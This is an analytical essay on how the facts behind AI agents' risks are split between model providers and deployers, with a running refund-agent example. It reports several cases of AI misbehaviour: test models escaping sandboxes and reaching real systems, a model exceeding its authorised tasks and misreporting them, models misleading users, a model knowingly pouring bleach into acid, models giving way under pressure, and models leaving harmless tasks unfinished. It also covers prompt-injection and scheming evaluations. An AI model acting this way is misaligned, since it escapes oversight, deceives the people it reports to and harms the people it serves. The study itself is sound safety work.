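# What AI model providers do not know about deployed agents, and what their risk assessments miss

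## Who builds an AI agent, who runs it, and how its risks are assessed

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human approval. A tool is any program, account or service the system can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Agents now write software, file expenses and answer customers. Several organisations are usually involved in each agent. One company trains the model, another may build it into a product, and a third uses that product with its own customers and records. The company that trains the model tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, mostly before release, and publishes the results. The other companies decide what the agent is for and what it can access. The facts that affect an agent's risks are therefore split among several companies, and those who assess the risks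 can use only the facts they have.

### The layers of an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and stops, an agent runs in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, a harness, tools and an environment. A customer-service agent that can issue refunds for an online shop, for example, has all four.

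The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Training gives it its knowledge and habits, but on its own it cannot look up an order or move money. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls the model requests and stores the conversation history. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, defines it as the whole software layer through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects outside itself. The wider definition suits the refund agent better. The tools are an order lookup, the payment company's refund function and an email account. The environment is where the agent runs and whatever it can reach from there, including order records, the returns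 policy, messages from strangers and real money. Anthropic points out that the same agent has different data access, and different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The harness sends the model this message, a description of each available tool, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions written by the shop or its supplier. The model responds with a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and returns the record, which shows a kettle delivered on Tuesday. The model then requests a refund of £40, and the harness forwards the request to the payment company, which issues the refund. At each step the model only produces text, which other software acts on.

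The shop can therefore limit refunds in more than one place. If it wants a member of staff to approve any refund above £100, it can write that into the system prompt as an instruction, which the model will usually follow. It can program the harness to hold any larger request until a person agrees. Or it can cap the agent's account at the payment company, so that a larger refund fails whatever the model and the harness send. The cap is part of the agent's permissions, meaning what its accounts technically allow it to read, change or delete.

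### Who decides each layer

Five parties share the decisions in the refund agent. The usual division looks like this:

| Party | In the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains the model and offers it to others | Training, and the safeguards that come with the model |
| System provider | A software firm that sells a customer-service agent under its own name | The harness, the general part of the system prompt, which tools the product supports |
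| Deployer | The shop | Its own refund rules, which accounts to connect and with what permissions, when staff step in |
| Tool supplier | The payment company | What a refund call does, and which limits the account can carry |
| User | The customer | What to ask for, and what to tell or show the agent |

Statutes give "provider" and "deployer" definitions of their own; in the table the words simply name who does what.

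Real companies often fill several of these rows. Anthropic trains Claude, sells the finished agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and reports productivity gains from agents in its own offices, so it is a model provider, system provider and deployer. OpenAI also fills all three roles with its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists use by the company's own employees for practical work as a separate stage before wider release. A shop with good engineers could write its own harness around a rented model, which would make it both system provider and deployer.

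How much the user controls also varies. According to Anthropic, users of Claude's own apps choose which tools to switch on and whether each action always runs, waits for approval or never runs. Someone who files expenses through Claude Cowork therefore sets many of the agent's permissions, while the shop's customer can only write messages.

### Remote access and downloaded weights

A model provider can offer its model in two ways. With remote access, the model stays on computers that the provider or a cloud company runs, and the harness sends every request there over the internet. Alternatively, the provider can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, for others to download and run on their own machines.

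When an agent uses a model remotely, the model's provider continues to run part of that agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest models, describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser limits on cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's filters flag a request in either field, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An agent's model can therefore change from one request to the next without the deployer doing anything. Providers can also monitor how their models are used. Anthropic requires Fable users to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring,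 according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI automatically monitors all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which is roughly behaviour its developers did not intend. Another company may also be involved, since customers can get Fable 5.2 through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes.

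When a model's weights are downloaded, whoever runs the copy has these controls. The model provider does not receive the requests, cannot reroute them and cannot recall the copies. Whoever runs the copy can also train the weights further and weaken the refusals learned in the original training. If the shop ran its refund agent this way on its own machines, it would operate the model layer too, and the shop or its supplier would have to install any filter or monitor around the model.

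### What a provider's risk assessment contains

A provider risk assessment consists of the model provider's tests and its judgement of what harm the model could cause, usually made before release. The provider publishes much of it in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes a system card as a technical report on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system. A full example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Version 5.2 replaced version 5.1 on 9 November, and its card seems to cover topics in the same order, judging by the commentator thezvi's walk-through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

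Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone with bad intentions. Anthropic identifies a threat and then sets thresholds for it. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use such weapons. The higher one, CB-2, is the ability to replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. Specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's assistance and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. On two automated virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Many of these tests used a "helpful-only" variant without the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the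 model can do. Similar tests cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Other tests look for harm that nobody requested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI looks for these behaviours using fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring of models at work inside the company, and AI auditors that keep altering a task to see whether the model will misbehave. Test designers often deliberately make misbehaviour more likely. Help Net Security reports that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, and made most of them solvable only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1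 and 39% for Mythos 5. Such rates are most useful for comparing models, because few ordinary tasks can be completed only by escaping.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A shop's customer makes such a claim by writing "your manager already approved this".

Safeguard tests concern the protections around the model, including filters that block or reroute requests and probes that scan tool results for prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic ran many of its injection tests twice, with the probes on and off, to measure how much protection the probes add.

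Anthropic sets a model's risk level from the capabilities of the release candidate and the trend across several snapshots tested during training. With Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in some cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to outside customers. OpenAI says that an internal advisory group and a board committee may examine the decision. A high capability score does not by itself block a release, though a model's behaviour can. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity; OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model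 release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped a planned October launch after tests in which the model went beyond its authorised tasks and misreported what it had done.

These are still judgements, and informed readers dispute them. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the company's pace of progress. thezvi objected that METR, an outside evaluator, had just estimated the acceleration from an internal Anthropic model of similar ability at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3.

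### Which agents Anthropic tested

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests in a fair range of set-ups. Some tests used no system prompt, and others used the one from Anthropic's chat service claude.ai, whose safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. To test how the model handles malicious programmers, Anthropic gave it the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt, then 61 forbidden and 61 permitted requests, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. In a sandbox where it could operate a computer's screen and command line, it refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks, such as covert surveillance. In another harness, which simulated several social media platforms with account bans and rate limits, a helpful-only variant ran an influence campaign over several simulated weeks.

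The injection tests cover the widest range of tasks: coding, general tool use, desktop control, and web browsing, which was tested inside the Claude Cowork harness. The security company Gray Swan ran one of the benchmarks, which has 37 scenarios. Some of its attacks try to trigger unintended payments, and these are probably the closest match to the refund agent's case. An older Claude model took over from Fable 5.1 in 23% of the runs on that benchmark and in about half of the coding runs, so the scores measure Fable 5.1 together with its filters and the older models that replaced it.

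Anthropic ran most of the card's tests in-house and is fairly open about their limits. Its alignment assessment focuses on the model, tested with a variety of harnesses and system prompts, and not on how changes in products such as Claude Code would affect behaviour. The automated part of that assessment includes little testing of very long tasks or of several agents working together. The influence campaign targeted simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught the recent cases in which its models reached files or systems beyond their test environments.

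The outputs of both forms of version 5.2 included suspicions of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. No one can test a model in every possible environment, so OpenAI relies on proxies. It warns that what it learns from internal use reflects its own researchers' work and may not carry over to other deployments. It says it is working to cover a wider range of harnesses and longer interactions.

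## What model providers and deployers each know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party has facts that another needs for a decision but lacks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, uses hiring as an example. Job candidates usually know more about their own abilities than the employer does, and the gap persists after hiring because constant supervision is too expensive and performance measures can mislead. The costs typically rise as the work becomes more complex and the employee gets more discretion. Kolt sees the same problem with AI agents, because people who want to use one are likely to know little about its abilities and limits beforehand, especially when the setting is new.

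Kolt writes about users and their agents. The lack of information is less one-sided between a model provider and a deployer. The shop with the refund agent is in much the same position as Kolt's employer, since it did not train the model and has seen few of the tests. But the provider also lacks information when it decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards, because the risk depends partly on what the shop and many other customers will let the model do.

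The definition requires that one party knows the fact and another needs it. To assess risk, the model provider needs to know whether the agent can pay out £100 or £100,000 without a person's approval, but not what the shop pays its supplier for kettles.

### The gap in both directions

In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described information that AI developers and deployers each need from the other. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) gives the example of an employer that uses AI to help with hiring, which might need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants and how the designers guarded against bias. Developers who lack information about deployment may make inaccurate claims about their products or fail to mention limitations. The developer of an image generator, for instance, needs to hear how others have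 adapted it and what has gone wrong in order to address deepfakes at scale. NTIA adds in a footnote that the information gap may be particularly large for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. NTIA drew on examples and public comments rather than measurements, and its report predates most of the agents now in use.

For an agent like the shop's, the facts divide roughly as follows.

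| Fact | Who usually holds it | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model provider | To judge whether the model suits this shop's customers |
| Known failure modes | Model provider | To decide which actions a person should approve |
| Coming model changes | Model provider | To retest the agent before the change |
| Permissions | Deployer | To estimate how far a wrong action could reach |
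| Quality of the records | Deployer, in part | To test the model on realistic material |
| Legal duties of the business | Deployer | To know which outputs would break a rule |
| Cost of an error | Deployer | To judge how serious a failure would be |

The system provider sits between the model provider and the deployer and knows some of what each knows, but it can also make it harder for the deployer to learn about the model. According to *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a critique of language technology in emergency settings, buyers can often only guess a model's training data from its outputs, and the details are even harder to see once another company has packaged the model into software and resold it. Engineers may then assume that a large company's model simply "works".

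In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine the system provider's position. Their example is a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They argue that the system provider will struggle to get the technical information needed to show that the system complies with the EU's AI Act, both before and after launch. The deployer may then be unable to oversee the system properly, and applicants bear the consequences. The study uses a simplified case to identify what information the system provider would need, and doesn't measure how often model providers refuse to supply it.

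*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about language models in software engineering. One, at a company under safety regulation, said that in such fields you need to know a tool's bugs or weaknesses before you can use it in daily work. That company had an experimental group of agents that rated how severe various malfunctions would be, but a person made the final evaluation because the company could not document the limits of the agents' behaviour. Another company was worried about model changes. Its engineers needed earlier versions of a model to stay available so that they could reproduce old results, and with an outside vendor, that became something to settle in the contract. The interviewers recruited through their professional networks and favoured companies already active in AI, so these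 are probably among the better-informed deployers.

The deployer's half of the table needs less proof because most of it is ordinary business knowledge. The shop knows, or can easily look up, what its payment account allows, how long customers have to return faulty goods, and what an angry customer costs. The model provider had none of this information when it trained the model.

### Do agents widen the gap?

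*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing asymmetries between model providers, system providers and deployers. Model providers generally have more technical expertise and money, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting in which an agent is used. An agent combines a model with a particular architecture, tools and operating environment, and the model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from that combination. The paper also describes a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so fragmented that no participant has a complete view. The participants include the companies that supply an agent's tools, and where several agents interact, no single company can obtain all the relevant information on its own.

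The claim is plausible because agents depend on more facts about their deployment than chatbots do. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about its returns policy has to tell the provider only the policy, the instructions and the kind of customer. Once the same model can issue refunds, the shop also has to describe the payment account, its limits, the order database, who can write to that database, and what happens after a mistaken payment. More of what determines the risk is then outside the provider's view. But this argument is based on how agents are built, and Gardhouse and colleagues do not measure how the gap changes when a chatbot becomes an agent. They also note that some risks, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are best handled at the model level whatever the deployment, so the provider can address them without knowing anything about the shop.

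If a risk arises only after deployment, neither the provider nor the deployer knows about it beforehand. This limits the provider's assessment, but not because the deployer knows more.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Statements that a model provider "does not know" something about deployed agents cover at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Often somebody already knows the fact but has not shared it. The shop knows the refund cap on its account, and the model provider knows roughly when it will retire the current model. Only this case is an information asymmetry in the strict sense, and disclosure can fix it. According to NTIA, the holder can provide the information in documents, or the people who need it can get it through access to the system. Both routes have drawbacks. Some of the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied restricted which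 data could leave their premises, so they often ran smaller, less capable models locally. A company that will not let its records reach a model provider's computers is unlikely to share them to improve the provider's tests.

In other cases, the fact could be found, but nobody has collected it. Suppose the shop's database contains duplicate orders, and we want to know how often the model would refund the wrong one. The provider has never seen the database and the shop has never run the test, so requiring both companies to disclose everything they know would not produce an answer. Someone would have to run the test and pay for it. Publishing a model's weights does not settle such questions either. Punzi and colleagues point out that closed models are opaque because companies keep them secret, but that even open models remain hard to understand.

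Finally, some facts do not exist until the agent is running. Before launch, nobody can look up which story the shop's customers will learn to tell the agent, because they have not used it yet. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its own office. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Months later, with improved models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better there. The same system then ran at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It's hard to think of a document Anthropic could have requested beforehand that would have contained this. A small trial can reveal some of these facts earlier. For the rest, the deployer needs limits from the first day on what the agent can do, a way to stop it, and monitoring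 after release.

It is easy to confuse what developers have not disclosed with what they do not yet know. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, Joshi (2025) complained in April 2025 that companies were deploying agents faster than developers could answer basic questions about them. One question was what information an agent retains about a user between sessions. The developer presumably knew this, or could find out from its own engineers, and needed only to publish it. Another was how reliably agents stop to ask for approval, after OpenAI's early agent Operator reportedly bought a dozen eggs for $31 when the user had only asked where to find the cheapest. Developers would need to run tests to answer that. Joshi also asked about the combined effect of many agents on the web, much of which had not yet occurred. Perhaps developers owed the public answers to all three questions, but they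 could have answered only the first immediately.

Some information that nobody has at first becomes available to the deployer once an agent is in use. After the refund agent has run for a month, its logs contain every claim that customers made and every refund that followed. The shop or its software supplier then has information that the model provider lacks, so disclosure becomes useful. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which concerns legal disputes over AI, describes such traces as the primary source of information about how a system behaves in practice. It lists them among the things that developers and deployers have and outsiders do not, along with the model, its training data, internal documentation and computing power. The list groups developers and deployers together, in contrast to the person who asks for evidence, although each holds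 different parts of what it covers.

### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure. It covers 30 prominent agents, with 45 fields of information for each, and draws on public material and correspondence with the developers up to 31 December 2025. The researchers did not test the agents. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. Across the whole index, 227 of 1,350 entries were empty, so more than half of the gaps were in these eight fields.

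Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Products that businesses use to build agents for their own workflows had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

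Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers, which run their own models. Staufer and colleagues note that this concentration may help evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models, but that one fault could affect many products. It also makes the information gap uneven, because a deployer has to learn about only one or a few models, while each of the three providers would have to learn about an enormous number of deployments. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from different providers, so even the system provider cannot know in advance which model it is assessing.

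An empty entry in the index means that a careful outsider could not find the information, though the company may still have it. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed an absence, and they acknowledge that the index may miss internal evaluations. One of their case studies shows how test results can exist without being public. HubSpot, which sells an agent builder called Breeze, states that a security firm has done penetration testing (trying to break into the system), but HubSpot publishes neither the method nor the results. Business customers may also receive unpublished documents under contract, so the index is better evidence of what the public can learn than of what deployers know.

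A blank entry is still some evidence that a company lacks good test results, because a company that had them would have an obvious reason to publicise them, particularly after researchers pointed out the blank. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries; 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. But confidentiality, legal caution or lack of time could also explain a blank, so I would not infer much about any single company from one. The index also leaves out agents built for one narrow field, such as a dedicated refund agent, and does not cover products released in 2026.

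A business creates a Breeze agent by filling in templates, while HubSpot supplies the platform and automatically selects an OpenAI model. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product in which neither side can fully see the other's contribution, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. They add that this ignorance can lead to sturdier designs. By default, Breeze requires a person to approve actions, a sensible precaution when HubSpot does not know what its customers will build, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

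### A deployer that never wrote down its rules

The definition assumes that a deployer knows its own setting, but many deployers know theirs only in pieces. Suppose the shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days, but experienced staff quietly make exceptions for regular customers. The staff hold this rule, so there is an asymmetry between the shop and everyone upstream. However, the shop cannot disclose the rule, or even put it in the agent's system prompt, until someone asks the staff and writes down their answers. If two members of staff would treat the same customer differently, there may be no rule to write down until a manager makes one.

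A workable way to tell why a provider lacks a fact about a deployed agent is to check whether anyone at the deployer could state it today. If someone could, the deployer has the fact but hasn't shared it. If the deployer would have to investigate first, nobody has collected the fact. If the deployer would have to make a decision first, the fact does not exist yet.

Interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues suggest that inquiry is often necessary. Different people maintained documentation, requirements, architecture and regulations in separate sources. The researchers report that no individual could keep a coherent view of a backlog of 100,000 tickets or of information scattered across departments. One participant said it was unfair to compare human developers with agents, since "the agents do not have all the information". The paper uses "information asymmetry" for this gap between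 an organisation and its own agent. The gap between companies is different but related, because a deployer that cannot assemble its knowledge for its own agent is unlikely to do so for a model provider.

Deployers may also lack basic facts about their own agents. In *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined "Responsible AI"* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Forrester writes that most of the AI leaders they talk to struggle to keep an inventory of their agents, much less a catalogue of the agents' instructions. This is one analyst's impression and is not based on a count. If it is roughly right, many deployers asked to report their agents' permissions and instructions to a model provider would have no existing list to send.

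### A laboratory that runs its own agents

When Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code on Anthropic's own software, the model provider and the deployer are the same company, so no information is split between companies, though one team may know things another does not. OpenAI has a similar advantage with ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see the deployment context, which most sellers of agents cannot. If the split between companies were the only problem, AI labs should be able to reliably assess the environments their own agents run in.

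Model providers cannot always get missing information by asking the other parties involved. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026), both laboratories learned in July 2026 that their models had got into real systems from test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic could not have learned of the connection by asking its outside testing partner, because nobody had checked and the partner did not know either. Since a partner was involved, this was not purely a case of a laboratory alone with its own agent, but checking the connections would still have helped where a duty to share information would not.

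This weakens the argument that model providers would assess deployed agents well if deployers told them more. A provider might learn everything the shop knows about its payment account, records and rules and still be wrong about the agent, because the shop was wrong too.

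## Why a provider's risk estimate depends on the deployment

Before release, a model provider might build a mock online shop and find that its model refunds the wrong customer once in every thousand attempts. A real shop that is thinking of using the model would like to know whether to expect the same rate, and what the mistakes will cost. The test cannot answer either question unless somebody also knows how the real shop differs from the mock one. The reasoning fits into three premises and a conclusion:

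1. How much harm an agent does depends on its deployment context as well as on its model.
2. The provider assesses the model before most of those contexts exist.
3. A test result carries over to a new context only if the differences are known and allowed for, or do not matter.
4. So the provider's risk estimate is conditional. It holds for the circumstances of the test, and for others that are alike in the ways that matter.

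### How well the premises hold up

According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

Context also changes how a model behaves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and users' workflows among the strong influences on a model's behaviour, and concludes that nobody can assess safety separately from the surrounding system. That conclusion goes further than the argument here needs, and probably too far for a few dangers.

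Sometimes a flaw in the model causes harm only in combination with a weakness in the system around it. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it, and notes that some failures involve both. If the refund agent accepts a customer's false claim that "your manager already approved this", a £100 cap on its account keeps the loss small, but without the cap the same mistake could be expensive.

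A provider assesses a model's risks before release, but a shop may connect the model months later and rewrite its system prompt every week after that. Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that pre-release tests are valuable, but that most take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. A provider can still study some deployment contexts before release, including its own products and the agents of existing customers who will move to the new model.

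The premise that test results carry over to deployment matters most. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that benchmark scores often fail to predict performance in actual deployments, though it takes this claim from earlier frameworks and does not measure it. Checking whether a result carries over also requires knowing what the result assumed, which an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case found hard to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind's concerned scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant just the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind gave the setting as "internal deployment" without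 detailing which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. DeepMind presumably knew much of this, since the deployment was its own.

A conditional estimate can still be true and useful. Drivers can use a braking distance measured on a dry road because they know to leave more room in the rain. A statement that 0.1% of the model's refunds are wrong "with clean order records and no refund above £100" would be much more useful to a shop than the 0.1% figure alone, because the shop could compare those conditions with its own.

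### The same test score in two deployments

A simple formula shows how far apart two deployments of one model can be:

**expected loss = consequential actions × chance of a harmful action × share not caught in time × loss per harm**

A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment. All the figures below are invented.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
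| Consequential actions a month | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share not caught in time | 5% | 80% |
| Loss per harm | $50 | $5,000 |
| **Expected loss a month** | **$50** | **$8,000** |

Suppose two deployments use the same model, with the same test score. In deployment A, a shop's agent issues small refunds, and staff review them before any money leaves. Each month the agent gets 20 refunds wrong, staff catch 19, and the other costs $50. In deployment B, a firm's agent pays suppliers with hardly any checks. Each month it makes two harmful payments, of which an average of 1.6 get through at $5,000 each. B loses $8,000 a month, 160 times as much as A, from a tenth as many harmful actions.

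The provider's test helps estimate only one of the four terms, the chance of a harmful action. For B's expected loss to be no higher than A's, the model could make at most one harmful payment in 160,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to see about 480,000 payments without a failure. B could eliminate most of the difference in expected loss by checking payments as carefully as A does, which would cut its own to $500.

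To know its model's total effect, a provider has to add up the losses of all its customers. With 99 customers like A and one like B, the total is $12,950 a month, and B alone accounts for 62% of it. The provider would learn little about B's losses from a test modelled on the typical customer.

The formula doesn't show how losses are distributed. An average loss of $5,000 could come from 100 errors of similar size, or from 99 errors of $50 and one of about $495,000, which a small firm might not survive. The terms also affect one another. A deployer that hears of a low error rate may stop checking, which raises the share of errors not caught. Some harms, such as a leaked medical record, have no obvious price.

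### Does the error rate carry over?

So far the chance of a harmful action has been 0.1% in both places. If B's supplier records are messier than the ones in the test, B's rate might be 1%, and its expected loss would be $80,000.

Some of the clearest recent evidence that rates can change with the deployment comes from simulated robots. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. One task is to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. The setups ranged from describing in a chat what a robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm one command at a time. In every setup, the model could find the information that revealed the hazard.

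Averaged over the six models, the hazardous action occurred in 14% of runs in chat and 47% in the simulator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Anyone who used its chat result to predict the robot's behavior would have underestimated the rate by a factor of forty, and would have rated the model as safe as the two GPT models in the experiment, which stayed at or below 10% throughout.

In 73% of the unsafe runs, the models flagged the hazard before acting. In one of these runs, DeepSeek recognised that mixing bleach and acid would release chlorine gas, decided to pour anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its report afterwards. A test of whether the model can spot hazards would not have revealed this problem.

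The same experiment also supports the objection that safety training may carry over from one setting to another. The rise came from the three models with downloadable weights. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights are not public, showed no measurable increase. Alt suggests that their developers' safety training may cover agents more broadly, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot establish causes. With only eleven tasks, the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 8.

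Even when the average is steady, an agent's behavior can also depend on the people around it. In the settings where Fable 5.2 issued commands step by step, it carried out the dangerous instruction immediately in 2 of 220 runs. In 54 more, it first declined, then gave way when a scripted operator insisted. How often people insist, and how often they are right to, varies between workplaces. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 such conversations, but they left between 19% and 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. At a shop, that would leave many customers without their refunds.

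The objection probably holds when well-trained models face dangers they can recognise, but even then somebody had to run the models in the new setting to find out. It is less convincing for ordinary mistakes, because a duplicate order in a database does not look dangerous the way bleach next to acid does.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

The best-known statement of a similar view is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be asked or answered about a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email asking somebody to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email. They conclude that the main defences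 against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with what information the model lacks when it answers a request, while the premises above concern what the provider lacks when it assesses the model. A chatbot and its provider tend to lack the same information, but an agent can have information that its provider doesn't. The refund agent can read the order record, the delivery date and the customer's earlier claims, none of which the provider saw. Likewise, an agent told to build a fake login page, write the email and send it can see most of the plot and could refuse on good grounds, although a careful attacker would split up the job. Giving models tools therefore weakens the essay's argument about what a model can judge, but it doesn't help the provider predict what will happen at the shop.

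The essay also covers less than its title suggests. It is mostly about misuse, and it says its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. It makes exceptions to the argument for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and for memorised copyrighted text. It hardly discusses models that pursue harmful aims without being asked. A model with that tendency would bring it to many deployments, so studying the model is a sensible way to look for it. The essay's biology example is also dated. It argued that information on creating pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were in the laboratory, but Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower of its thresholds for help with biological weapons.

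*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply published two months later, objected to the blanket claim. It argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that deciding which takes careful thought. This is right, but where to put a safeguard is a separate question from where one can measure a risk. Training a model to distrust unverified claims of approval is a good safeguard for the refund agent, and it belongs in the model, but nobody could work out the shop's losses from the model alone.

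### Dangers that a provider can assess largely on its own

Some dangers barely depend on who the customer is. If a model can supply the missing expertise for a biological weapon, the damage is much the same whether the user reached it through a shop's chat window or rented access directly. A provider can therefore test for the most the model could do. It can take a variant that doesn't refuse requests, like Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, give it good tools and plenty of computing time, and have specialists try as hard as they can to make it succeed. If the model still fails, it will almost certainly fail in a shop's weaker set-up as well, so the provider has an upper limit on what the model can do there without knowing anything about the shop.

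The EU's voluntary code of practice has similar provisions for providers of the most capable models. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, providers should draw out a model's abilities with tools attached, and should leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code requires them to always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

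The reliability of an upper limit depends on how hard the testers try. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers would try hard, because a developer that built a powerful attack with its own model would have to admit to releasing something dangerous. They wanted outside organisations to lead such tests. Their worry is reasonable, though providers do sometimes publish unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it rated two of its released models Critical for cybersecurity.

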